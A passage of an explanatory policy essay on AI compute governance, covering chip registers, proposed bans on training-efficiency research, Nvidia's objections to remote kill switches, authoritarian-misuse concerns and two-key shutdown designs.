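Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less computing than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but officials would eventually have to find clusters too small to detect. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. They point out that the transformer design behind today's language models alone accounted for about two years of progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so a government could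 interview them and protect whistleblowers. It would still have to define the forbidden research, which Barnett and colleagues rate as only moderately ready.

The best time to build a register is therefore before a halt. If officials track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden ones only once, among the chips that companies bought before tracking began. Each year of delay adds to the number of untracked chips, which has been growing quickly.

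### Objections to a built-in switch

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). He also noted that Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centers.

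Nvidia was under pressure from both the US and Chinese governments. In May 2025 members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to add location tracking and leaves room for remote off switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports. Nvidia denied that they did. A chip that Washington could switch off would be hard to sell in China, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose off switches.

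Part of Reber's argument concerns switches that work without the user's knowledge, but the licences in these proposals would be public knowledge. The proposals also concentrate on large clusters of AI chips, so a law could exempt hospital scanners. Some designers would publish the plans for the security circuits so that outside experts could look for flaws. These replies narrow the objection but don't remove it, because a publicly known switch can still have a flaw, and anyone who found it could disable a large part of a country's computing at once. Meters, seals and inspectors would avoid that danger, because an attacker would have to go from building to building.

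Nvidia has since accepted location tracking for foreign buyers, but that is still a long way from letting a government turn the chips off.

The harder objection, which Scher and colleagues accept, is that centralising chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the current course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. That reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Scher and colleagues also propose safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

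Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each block the other's decisions, but a national agency running a purely domestic system would have no rival able to block its decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its control over exports to win promises from Anthropic. An official who controlled chip licences could put the same pressure on any lab by letting its licences run out.

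A country could divide the power to shut down chips by requiring two keys, for example one held by the agency and one by a court. The designers would then have to decide what happens if a key holder fails to respond. Either key holder could block a halt by doing nothing if the chips keep running by default, or shut down the whole industry the same way if they stop by default. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype.
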